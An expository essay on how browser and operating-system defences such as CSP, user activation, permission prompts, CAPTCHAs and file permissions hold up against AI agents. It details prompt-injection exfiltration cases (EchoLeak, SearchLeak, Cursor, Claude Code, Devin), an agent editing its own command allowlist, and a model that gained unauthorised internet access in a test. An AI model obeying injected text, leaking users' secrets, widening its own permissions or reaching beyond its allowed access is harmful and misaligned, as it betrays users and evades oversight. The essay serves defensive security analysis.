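CSP is a second line of defence against cross-site scripting when escaping or sanitising fails. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) measured how well it worked. They extracted every policy from a Google search index of about 106 billion addresses, removed duplicates and automatically checked each remaining policy for known mistakes and for listed hosts that would let an attacker run a script anyway.

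| Set of policies | Number | Share that an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Those without obviously unsafe settings | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Most of the failures were simple, since 87.63% of the enforced policies meant to restrict scripts allowed inline scripts without requiring a nonce. Of the hosts with a policy, 99.34% got no benefit from it against cross-site scripting.

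The third row matters more here, because those site owners had avoided the obvious errors. Most of its bypasses used the listed hosts. Some hosts had an address that returned a script whose contents the requester could partly choose. Others offered a copy of AngularJS, a popular library that runs expressions it finds in the page. Neither is dangerous by itself, so the people running those hosts had no reason to remove them. According to Weichselbaum and colleagues, the policies assume that listed hosts serve only safe content. Of the 15 hosts that sites listed most often for scripts, 14 violated this assumption, two of them only if the policy also contained another unsafe setting. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length.

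"CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!" recommends replacing host lists with nonces and the new `strict-dynamic` keyword, which lets an approved script load further scripts. Google had tried a host list for its Maps Activities application and made five major changes to it during 2015 to keep the application working. The list grew to 15 long entries and still contained an unsafe address. After switching to nonces and `strict-dynamic`, Google had not needed to change the policy again by the time the paper was published.

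Adoption has grown a lot since then. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found a policy on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites, or about 21%, more than twice as many as in 2022. Nonces appeared in 24.7% of the policies and `strict-dynamic` in 1.6%, while 46.8% contained `unsafe-inline`. Helme's crawler visits only home pages, so it misses stricter policies that some sites reserve for account or payment pages. The 2025 *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, found `unsafe-inline` in 92% of script rules. The two figures probably differ mainly because many sites use CSP only to control framing or to force encrypted connections. Neither survey tested the listed hosts for bypasses, so neither shows whether the failure rate from 2016 has improved.

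### An attack without a script

CSP controls what the browser loads and runs. The instruction in the kettle review for an assistant to misuse the shopper's account is just text in the shop's own page, so even the strictest policy would let an agent read it.

The meaning of data also matters when it leaves the page, but CSP allows or blocks a request based on its destination. A request to a permitted destination can therefore carry anything that fits in an address. An image's address contains a path and often parameters, and the receiving server usually logs both. If a policy permits images from `images.example`, the browser will request an address there whether it ends in the name of a photograph or someone's bank balance.

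A developer or a script writes these addresses on a conventional page, but on a chat assistant's page the model can write them too, because the page displays its answer as formatted text with links and images. An injected instruction can therefore make the model write an image address that contains private data, and the browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a CSP header that generally stopped images from loading.

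This reverses the priorities of the 2016 paper, in which Weichselbaum and colleagues argued that rules for images and forms add security only when the policy already stops injected scripts, since a script can bypass them. In the chat case, the attacker doesn't need a script, and the rule for images may be the last obstacle.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailbox, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee an e-mail, even if the employee never opened it or clicked on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the e-mail along with private data, the answer could leak some of that data to the outsider. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account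 of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711.

Several defences should have stopped this.

| Defence | What it assumed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Only employees could use Copilot | An outsider had no way to instruct it | Copilot read e-mail from outside |
| A classifier screened text for prompt injection | An injected instruction looks as if it is meant for an AI | The e-mail read like a request to the employee |
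| Software removed outside links and images from answers | The software recognised every way of writing them | The formatting language allowed others |
| CSP restricted images to listed hosts | A listed host would not pass a request on | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched outside addresses on request |
| Copilot named its sources | The employee could see which e-mail had shaped the answer | The e-mail got Copilot to leave it out |

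Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fully fixed it in May 2025, and it was publicly disclosed on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10 in the official record, as reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

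Ravia and the case study both present EchoLeak as the first of its kind. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Rehberger also calls the flaw reported in 2023 "zero-click". Ravia's claim to novelty depends on the narrower point that the victim never had to direct the assistant to a hostile page or document. This makes the attack more practical, since anyone can send an e-mail, but the data left by a familiar route.

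### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot, through its Enterprise Search feature. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as an instruction. A single click on it made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

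Microsoft's software neutralised images in Copilot's answers, but only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. CSP still limited images to listed hosts, but one of these was Bing, whose servers would fetch an outside address through its image search.

The last step repeats EchoLeak almost exactly, with Bing in place of Teams. Bing was also on the image list that Ravia published in 2025, so the fix for the Teams route had not addressed how the other listed hosts could be misused.

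A system that labels data by source would have marked the EchoLeak e-mail as untrusted because it came from outside the company. But the SearchLeak instruction arrived where the user's own query normally goes, so to label it correctly, the system would have had to distinguish a query the user typed from one a link had filled in.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, reports that the company had fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it. Microsoft rated it critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The records for both flaws classify them as command injection, which covers failures to neutralise special elements in a command. This category fits EchoLeak's e-mail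 especially poorly, because a request in ordinary English has no special elements to neutralise.

### The old bug and the new reader

The relays in Teams and Bing are examples of *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to request an address the outsider chooses. Taler notes that this class of bug is more than ten years old. It doesn't require a language model, and a hostile script in Copilot's page could probably have used the same relays. This class of bug is closely related to the weakness Weichselbaum and colleagues found. CSP assumes that listed hosts serve only safe content, and when a site uses it to keep data in, it also assumes that those hosts don't pass requests on.

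A conventional mail program with the same policy and relay would have displayed the EchoLeak e-mail. The attacker would have had to fix the address of any image in it before sending the e-mail, so the address couldn't have included the contents of another message. Stealing those contents would normally require code that searches the mailbox and builds an address from what it finds, and CSP exists to keep such code out. Copilot searched the mailbox and built the address because an e-mail asked it to. Ravia compares Copilot to a privileged program that fetches protected files for an unprivileged one, which is much the same as Hardy's confused deputy.

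SearchLeak also needed both an injected instruction and a relay. Taler points out that without the instruction, the attacker could not have got hostile markup into the answer, and that without the relay, CSP would have blocked the request. Fixing either one would therefore have stopped the attack. The relay is much easier to fix, though the fix covers only one service. A developer can change that service to refuse outside addresses and then test it, but nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in what it reads.

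### Shorter lists

Taler advises companies to review their lists for any host that fetches addresses on request. Reviewing Copilot's list would have been a lot of work. The image list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, and 11 of them use a wildcard to admit every subdomain. Each entry may cover many services run by different teams, and a team can add a relay later without knowing the host is on anyone's list.

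Weichselbaum and colleagues found that listing a particular path instead of a whole host is not a reliable restriction. To protect users' privacy, browsers stop enforcing the path after a *redirect*, a reply that sends the browser to another address. If any listed host has an open redirect, an attacker can use it to reach unlisted paths on the other listed hosts.

A short list can work well. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that read hostile web pages and found that a list of four permitted hosts cut leakage to zero, while wrapping outside text in tags that marked it as untrusted gave no measurable benefit. The software applied the list when the agent tried to use a tool, so the result didn't depend on whether a page had persuaded the model. Somebody can also check four hosts for relays, which is hardly possible for Copilot's 29 entries. However, an agent limited to four hosts can't do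 much on the open web.

*Environment Steering* (2026) proposes guarding "the destination, never the content", with a new list of permitted destinations for each task. If the user asks an agent to send a report to a colleague, that colleague is the only permitted recipient. According to the paper, this is enough to prevent data theft, whatever the message contains, as long as the user's task names the destination.

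That seems right for an e-mail to one person. It is weaker for a website, because the user can name the host without knowing who will read what the agent sends there. A user may well name GitHub, where an attacker can read public comments. The named host might also relay requests, as Teams and Bing did. If the user names no site, as when asking for the best kettle under £50, *Environment Steering* does not restrict which addresses the agent visits, because a list would break the task. An agent is also most likely to encounter a stranger's instructions during this kind of open-ended browsing.

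CSP controls what a page loads, but leaves gaps in where it can send data, such as navigation to a new page. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) describes a separate, stricter header that covers nearly all the connections a page can start, including navigation and redirects, and blocks any that the site hasn't listed. Chrome introduced the feature in version 152 after the trial, partly because AI-generated code inside a web application might send data out. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that a strict list can stop people from signing in through an outside account provider unless the site lists that provider.

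A connection allowlist would not have stopped the relays. The browser can check a redirect because it makes the next request itself, but when Bing fetches an outside address, the browser can check only its own request to Bing, which the list permits.

### Links that nothing loads automatically

Another defence is to stop software from loading images or links that a model writes. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft doesn't expect to block every prompt injection, so it tries to design products in which a successful one does no harm. For example, it deterministically blocks data theft through images in a model's answer, as well as some untrusted links.

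SearchLeak shows how such a guarantee can fail in practice. The software followed a deterministic rule, removing every image, but applied it after the browser had acted. Taler recommends cleaning an answer as the browser displays it, an ordinary engineering fix that would work regardless of what the model had read.

Many people use agents through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, which fetch any link in a message to show a preview. PromptArmor notes that a preview makes the same kind of network request as a click, so data can leave as soon as the agent replies. The CSP on the assistant's website doesn't apply to this request, because the chat app makes it. Willison (2024) described the same problem in Slack and Discord, and passed on Rehberger's observation that an app posting to Slack can switch the previews off. This safeguard depends on each app's developer knowing to use it.

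Without automatic loading, an attacker has to get the user to click a link. That is safer, but a link in an assistant's answer looks trustworthy, and few people read the whole address before clicking.

### Addresses that were already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says that lists of trusted sites are not a complete solution. A trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public, using an index of addresses found on the open web by a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

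The reasoning is that an address recorded independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain data from it. Chrome's fixed check on model-written addresses, which Parker describes, relies on the same idea. The rule still requires no understanding of content, but it checks the whole address instead of only the host. It should therefore also catch relays like those in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because an address the model had just written to include data from a private e-mail would not be in the index, even if the host was Microsoft's.

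An agent can still leak a little information through its choice of public pages to visit. If it chooses among 16 known pages, each choice can convey up to four bits. Embrace The Red suggests preventing repeated visits to the same address within a session, which would slow the leak. That may be enough to protect a long document, but it may not protect a six-digit login code, which contains only about 20 bits.

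The check also cannot verify legitimate addresses that are new or personal, such as a link to a private document or a page of search results. In these cases, OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes either showing the user the information that would be sent and asking them to confirm, or blocking the request and telling the agent to find another way. Seeing the data is more helpful than a general warning about a link, though the user still has to recognise that something is wrong.

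OpenAI claims only that the address check guards against quiet leaks through the address itself. The check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop an agent from typing an account number into a form on a well-known site, as agents did in the study by Wang and colleagues.

Developers also have to apply the check everywhere a product fetches something. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's earlier version of the check was missing from its macOS and iOS apps. In 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a hole in the restrictions on Claude's web-fetching tool, a design Willison had admired.

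## Checks that presume a person at the controls

If an assistant's links load only when someone clicks them, the click is a security check. Browsers use clicks this way in many other places. They also rely on people to answer permission prompts, notice false web addresses and keep passwords away from onlookers. These checks treat a simple event, such as a key press, as evidence that a person wanted the result or at least had a chance to object, but an agent can also press the key.

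### A recent click

A page's scripts can open new windows or fill the whole screen, and malicious scripts would do so constantly if browsers let them. Browsers therefore restrict such features through *user activation*, a record of whether the user has interacted with the page (Ahmed and Medley, *Making user activation consistent across APIs*).

MDN's *Transient activation*, from a reference site for web developers, lists pressing a mouse button, lifting a finger from a touchscreen and pressing almost any key as the events that count. Moving the mouse or turning its wheel doesn't count, because people may do these things without intending anything. According to WebKit's *The User Activation API*, the event starts a timer, hidden from the page, that runs for perhaps a few seconds. Opening a window uses up the activation, so one click can't produce ten pop-ups. Browsers also keep a longer-lasting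 record of whether the user has interacted with the page. According to MDN's *Sticky activation*, they can use it to stop certain features in another site's frame from running as soon as the page loads.

The browser takes an input event as evidence that the user has, in MDN's words, "directly and meaningfully interacted" with the window. This evidence was weak even before agents, because a site can draw a fake "play" button, and a person who clicks it permits a pop-up without knowing it.

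The browser ignores clicks that a page's own script fakes, but it counts any click that reaches the page from outside, whether or not a person made it. One of the tests that browser makers share, reproduced on Searchfox, has an automated driver click on a page and requires the browser to report user activation. Clicks that an agent sends through a similar interface would presumably count too. User activation still stops a script from acting alone, but it can't distinguish a click the user wanted from one the agent made because of a sentence on the page.

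### Permission prompts and the address bar

A site needs permission to use the camera or the user's location, so the browser prompts the user. If the user agrees, the browser may store the answer for that origin. The next time the site turns on the camera, the browser checks the stored answer and treats it as continued consent. This is usually reasonable, because a person who opens a video-meeting site probably wants to be in a meeting.

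*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent running as an extension in the user's own browser inherits the permissions the user has already granted to sites. If the user has allowed a meeting site to use the camera, the camera can come on when the agent opens that site, without a new prompt. The original prompt is harder for an agent to get past because the browser draws it outside the page, where an agent confined to the page can't click. An agent that operates the whole screen might be able to.

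The browser shows a site's origin in the address bar and relies on the user to notice if it is wrong. Iqbal cites a test in which Comet was told to order an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart online shop. Comet sometimes entered the user's stored address and card details without asking first and finished the order in seconds, so the user had no reason to look at the address bar.

People often overlook a false address too, and software could be better at spotting one. A password manager compares the page's origin with the one stored alongside the password, so it doesn't offer the password on an imitation of a bank's site, however convincing the page looks. This works only for sites where the user already has an account. For a shop the user has never visited, there is no stored origin to compare, and a person would have to judge from the name, the prices and the general look of the site.

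### Masked passwords

Password fields show dots to hide the password from someone looking over the user's shoulder. The browser checks only that the page's author marked the field as a password. The design assumes that anyone the password must be hidden from can see the screen but not the data behind it. The page's own scripts can still read the characters.

An agent that works from screenshots sees dots in a masked field, as a bystander would, but one that reads the page's underlying structure may get the actual characters. In the browser tests described earlier, Roesner and Kohlbrenner also asked each agent what a user had typed into ordinary and masked fields.

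| Product | Reads ordinary typed text | Reads masked text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | if logged in | if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | yes | no |
| Brave Leo AI, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | no | no |

The two products that read masked text are also among the four that could act on pages, so a successful injection might obtain a password the user had typed but not yet submitted. The tests couldn't show whether the software or only the model kept Chrome, Comet and ordinary Atlas from reading masked text.

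### CAPTCHAs and their decline

Unlike the checks above, the name CAPTCHA makes the need for a person explicit, as it stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." In the 2003 paper *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford described how a website could set a task that people could do and programs could not. They saw a benefit even if the test failed, because a program that passed it would have solved an open problem in artificial intelligence.

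*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic. The task should be easy for a person and expensive for software, so that anyone registering thousands of accounts has to pay for each one. A CAPTCHA can therefore be useful even if programs sometimes solve it, as long as solving it costs more than the account is worth.

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. As programs learned to read these, websites began asking users to choose pictures, and later to drag or rearrange puzzle pieces. Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues reported in 2016 that their program solved about 71% of Google's picture challenges. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and two colleagues reported solving all of them. Both groups built their programs for this purpose, but a general-purpose model can now read distorted letters without special preparation. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models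 on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Four of the five leading models transcribed the distorted text correctly every time, and the fifth did so 97.75% of the time.

The newer kinds were harder. Across all ten, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. When the researchers made five of the puzzles harder, the best score was 62%.

Many real CAPTCHAs also check how the visitor reached the answer, for instance whether the visitor moved the mouse like a person. Song and colleagues added a simplified check of this kind to eight of their puzzle types. The table compares success rates on those eight types.

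| Model | Correct answer is enough | Plausible interaction also required |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |

So in June 2026 the puzzle itself was already a weak barrier, and checks on behaviour provided much of the remaining protection. That protection was weakening by October, when some of the same researchers published results for newer models. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used nine puzzle types that check behaviour. With the same existing agent software, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% of the time and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%. GPT-5.5 reached 80% with software that the researchers had written for the task. GPT-5.4 had scored higher in the June study, which suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up and that a single percentage is a poor measure of a model.

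Training on CAPTCHAs also helps. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, a March 2026 study, it raised an open model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 56.8% on the same test. All these figures come from test pages that researchers built. A commercial service can also look at a visitor's network address and history, and change its puzzles when it notices a problem.

Reports from real use are mixed. According to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to the internet during a test and tried to register with PyPI, an index of Python software, but the sign-up CAPTCHA stumped it. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of what seems to be the same episode, in which the model spent so long deliberating over a simple set of images that the challenge expired. Schneier had also read unofficial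 reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA game, and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe.

These accounts are compatible, because an agent can be unreliable on any one puzzle and still get through often enough to matter. At a success rate of 45%, at least one of three independent tries would succeed about 83% of the time. A site can limit the number of tries, but the limit also shuts out people who are bad at puzzles. Solving time is still an obstacle to mass registration, since GPT-5.5 needed almost two minutes per puzzle on average even with the purpose-built software, but it hardly hinders an agent that needs only one account.

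### Scores, phones and signatures

In April 2026, Google made its widely used reCAPTCHA service part of a larger platform. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes three ways to deal with a visitor without showing a picture puzzle.

The platform usually monitors a visit in the background, from registration to payment, and scores its risk. InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that the website receives this score with reason codes and can base its own rules on them. Most people never notice the check, but it still depends on software behaving differently from people, and the jump between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows how quickly that can change. The difference has not disappeared, since Song and colleagues cite other work in which touch behaviour alone distinguished agents from people. But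 Fortune (2026) notes that detection systems can count only automated traffic that declares itself or matches a known signature, so it is hard to know how much they miss.

If a visitor looks suspicious, the site can display a QR code for them to scan with a phone. This challenge tests whether the visitor has a suitable phone, although Zhen calls it "AI-resistant" and says that it proves human presence. Google's support page lists the requirements as an iPhone or iPad with at least version 15 of its operating system, or an Android device with a recent version of Google Play Services. This looks like a form of *device attestation*, in which software on a device provides evidence that the device is genuine. Attestation makes fraud more expensive, because a phone costs more than a puzzle solution. But a genuine phone does not establish that a person is using it and understands what they are approving.

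The phone check also excludes some people. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that Android phones without Google's software fail it by default. The support page calls the check experimental and lists visual and audio challenges for anyone who can't complete it. As long as those alternatives remain, a program that can solve them doesn't need a phone.

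In the third method, agents identify themselves, and websites no longer try to tell people from programs. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes, an agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the website verifies the signature with a published key. Google's platform accepts these signatures and lets a website allow or block visitors by agent identity, type of automation or risk score.

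Signing requests returns the web to the kind of rule the older boundaries use, where the decision depends on who is asking. An agent can't forge a signature without the key, however well it understands content. But a dishonest agent can leave its requests unsigned and try to pass as a person, so the website still has to decide what to do with everyone who doesn't sign. A signature also doesn't show why the agent made a request. If a review persuades a shopper's properly signed agent to buy the wrong kettle, the shop sees a valid signature and a normal order.

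### Asking the user to confirm

The usual repair for all these checks is to bring the person back at the important moments. Parker describes three such moments in Chrome:

- Before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or personal medical information, Chrome asks the user.
- Before Chrome signs in to a site with a stored password, it asks again. The password manager supplies the password, and the model has no direct access to it.
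- Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential step, the agent tries to pause. It either asks for permission or hands the step to the user.

Chrome also shows a log of the agent's steps, and the user can stop the task or take over at any time.

Only the last of these depends on software judging what a button does. A button labelled "continue" may complete a purchase on one site and turn a page on another, and if the software misjudges it, the user never sees a question.

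Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that agents often blocked their simple injections by asking the user before acting. They still advise against relying on users to pay attention, because earlier research on browser warnings showed that people overlook warnings and become less careful when prompted often.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports similar evidence from users of AI agents. It recruited 16 people through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, of whom nine used agents daily and seven weekly or less. Before the experiment, only three said that they read permission prompts carefully, while 13 said that they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. These are self-reports from a small group, and the wider public may behave differently, but people who use agents every day see the most prompts.

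The participants then did nine tasks involving files, a command line and messages, using both ordinary prompts and ConLeash, a system that offers permissions of different breadth. They granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash. A limited permission reduces the damage even if the user chose it without much thought. ConLeash also asks fewer questions, because it doesn't ask again about actions within a limit the user has already set. In three of the tasks, participants wrote a standing rule in ordinary language, such as "never send this tax form to anyone", and the system enforced it while a real agent worked.

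*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files outside the laboratory, and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt had told the user too little. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often careful review prevents one.

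Approving everything can feel sensible to the user. If one request in 500 is harmful, someone who approves every request unread is right 499 times out of 500 and saves a lot of time. Their experience gives them no reason to start reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a tool that learns from them could wrongly treat them as signs of trust. One interviewee did refuse several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had meant to set.

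Even a user who reads every prompt sees only one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses actions that are acceptable alone but complete something harmful when combined with earlier ones, and proposes organising the prompt around the combined consequences. That should help with a sequence of file operations, but it is less clear what the prompt should show a shopper whose agent has read 40 reviews.

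### If the browser knows that an agent is acting

Several of these checks fail because the browser treats the agent's actions as the user's. A browser with a built-in agent can distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's, and could use that distinction in its checks.

The browser could then treat agents separately without requiring the model to judge what a page says. User activation could have its own category for agents, so that an agent's click might open an ordinary link but not a file chooser, unless the task requires one. The browser could suspend stored camera and location permissions while an agent is in control, and ask the user again if the agent needs them. It could also hide the contents of password fields from the agent and let the password manager fill them, as Chrome already does for stored passwords.

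The same changes are harder to make for agents that run outside the browser. If an agent operates the computer's mouse and keyboard, the browser may not be able to tell its clicks from the user's, so the operating system would have to report where they came from. An extension that can run scripts inside a page, as Claude for Chrome can, could read a password field much as the page's own scripts do, so the browser would have to restrict the extension itself.

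The address bar can no longer warn the user, who isn't looking at it. Software can check the addresses of familiar sites instead, and Parker's list of sensitive addresses is a small step in that direction. For now, either the model must decide whether an unfamiliar shop is honest, or the browser must interrupt the user to decide.

CAPTCHAs lose more of their usefulness. If a browser tells a website that an agent is acting, the site doesn't need a puzzle to find out. A shop that welcomes shopping agents has little reason to separate them from people anyway. It wants to know whose agent has arrived, what the agent is allowed to do and how many orders it has placed in the last hour. A CAPTCHA can't help with those questions, but signatures and rate limits can.

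Confirmation prompts need a real person more than any other check here. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest reserving certain sensitive actions for real users through a secure interface, which would mean a button the agent cannot press. A browser can probably provide one for its own agent. A click would then be reliable evidence that a person was there, but it would not show that the person had read the question.

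## User accounts, file permissions and secrets within reach

Confirmation prompts protect only the actions that trigger them, and reading a file often doesn't. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely at launch but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. The operating system still limited which files it could read, but that limit depends on the user, not the program.

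### One account for every program

Unix systems, which include Linux and macOS, give each user account a number. Every file records its owner's number, a group of users and nine permission bits, which determine whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute the file. Every running program carries the number of the user who started it. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) chooses which bits to apply:

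1. If the program's user number matches the file's owner, the kernel applies the owner's three bits.
2. If it doesn't match but the user belongs to the file's group, the kernel applies the group's three bits.
3. Otherwise, the kernel applies the three bits for everyone else.

The administrator's account, called root, bypasses almost all of this.

Many developers log in to remote servers with a tool called SSH, which proves their identity with a private key. The key is a file in the developer's home directory, and its permission bits normally let only the owner read it.

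| Program that tries to read the key | Started by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | the developer | allowed |
| A text editor | the developer | allowed |
| A game | the developer | allowed |
| A coding agent | the developer | allowed |
| SSH | another ordinary user | refused |

SSH refuses to use a private key that other users can read, but it can't stop the developer's other programs from reading the key. Some systems add checks for individual programs, but only for certain locations. macOS, for example, asks the user before a program first opens the Documents folder.

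### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Ambient authority* is permission that a program holds because it runs as a given user, without naming or requesting it. When a developer starts a text editor, it gets the right to read their private key and tax return and to delete their photographs.

In a capability system, a program starts with no access and receives tokens that grant access to particular objects, like those Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler. The Unix command line has something similar. If a developer types `wc notes.txt`, the word-counting program receives the file's name and opens it with the developer's authority. If the developer types `wc < notes.txt`, the command shell opens the file and passes the open file to the program. The program then doesn't need permission to open anything, but ordinary Unix lets it keep that permission. A capability system would take it away,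 so even a malicious word counter could read only the notes.

A file chooser can work the same way. On some systems, the operating system provides the window where the user picks a file, and the program gains access only to that file. Choosing the file grants the permission, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission question.

Android phones separate programs differently, giving each app its own user ID so that traditional file permissions keep apps out of one another's private files. An app must ask for access to shared resources such as the camera or the contact list. This separation helps less when one app does many jobs. An assistant that answers mail, books travel and pays bills needs access to the accounts for all three, so one program can again reach most of what its owner can.

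### Programs that don't look around

Ambient authority was tolerable on desktop computers because ordinary programs do one job and don't search for everything they can access. A text editor can read the user's private key, but it has no code to search the disk for keys, and text in a document can't make it start searching.

Malware has always broken this assumption. A password-stealing program also runs as the user, so people use virus scanners and signed software to try to avoid running it. The program is still limited, because its author has to know in advance where credentials are usually stored or what they look like.

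An agent can break the assumption without being malware or having a list of places to look. Suppose a developer's files include a note that a former colleague's account still works on the test server, with the password on the next line. A search for known patterns would probably miss the password because it has no standard format. A language model that reads the note can work out that it contains a credential and which server it opens. If the developer has asked the agent to repair something on that server and the agent's own login fails, the agent may treat the colleague's login as a solution. The kernel allows the agent to read the note because the developer has permission to read it.

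Agents that run on a user's own computer and connect to the user's accounts also need some credentials for their ordinary work, such as keys for the model provider's service and logins for other services, as well as access to local files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents of this kind. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input.

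Sharing an account with the user can even let an agent change its own limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Amp, a coding agent that kept its list of pre-approved commands in a settings file it could edit. An injected instruction could therefore get the agent to approve more commands for itself. File permissions did not prevent this, because users may normally edit their own settings. The paper recommends preventing agents from changing such files on their own and requiring a person to approve any changes.

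### Documents shared with the whole company

A similar problem arises in offices even when no passwords are involved. Suppose a manager shares a salary spreadsheet with everyone in the company because that is quicker than listing three names. The mistake may do no harm for years, because nobody reads every document they have permission to open. To find the spreadsheet, a colleague would have to know it exists or happen to search for the right words.

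An assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can search every file an employee is allowed to open. If a new employee asks how the company sets pay, it may find a pay spreadsheet and quote from it. This requires no attacker or bug, because the assistant shows only what the employee already had permission to see. Company search engines could already turn up such files, so the change is partly one of degree. But a search engine matches words and returns a list of documents, whereas an assistant can find the relevant line in a file whose name means nothing to the person asking.

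Microsoft has acknowledged the problem in its own products. In 2024 it introduced Restricted SharePoint Search, a setting in its document-sharing system that limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites while administrators review permissions. The setting deliberately once again makes some files hard to find, without changing who may open them. This gives a company time, but anyone who has the link can still open the salary spreadsheet.

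Correcting the permissions is the lasting fix, but it is slow. A company may have millions of files, and often nobody remembers why a folder is open to everyone. An assistant's ability to understand content, which causes the problem, could also help find files that look sensitive and are shared too widely.

### Secrets disclosed by coding agents

Developers often keep secrets close to their code. An API key, which authorises a program to use an online service, may be stored in a file called `.env` in the project folder. It may also be in an environment variable, a named value that a program normally passes to every other program it starts. Both are convenient because any tool the developer runs can find the key without being told where it is.

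*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses three coding agents that security researchers manipulated into disclosing such secrets. Claude Code read hostile text in a source file and sent out keys from the `.env` file. Anthropic had required approval for many commands that can contact outside servers but had mistakenly exempted one. Devin read hostile text on a website and leaked environment variables and other secrets through its ordinary tools.

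An attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, best shows how far ambient authority extends. Hostile text in a ticket from Jira, a system for tracking project work, could make Cursor disclose secrets from the project, as well as cloud credentials that were stored elsewhere on the developer's computer and had nothing to do with the ticket. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmations, either for Jira or generally. Simple rewording got past the model's own safeguards.

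For Devin, the paper recommends refusing access to sensitive environment files unless the current task authorises it. For Cursor, it recommends limiting the agent to the folders it is working in. The paper notes that the right limits may depend on what the user has asked for, and that overly tight limits would make the agent less useful.

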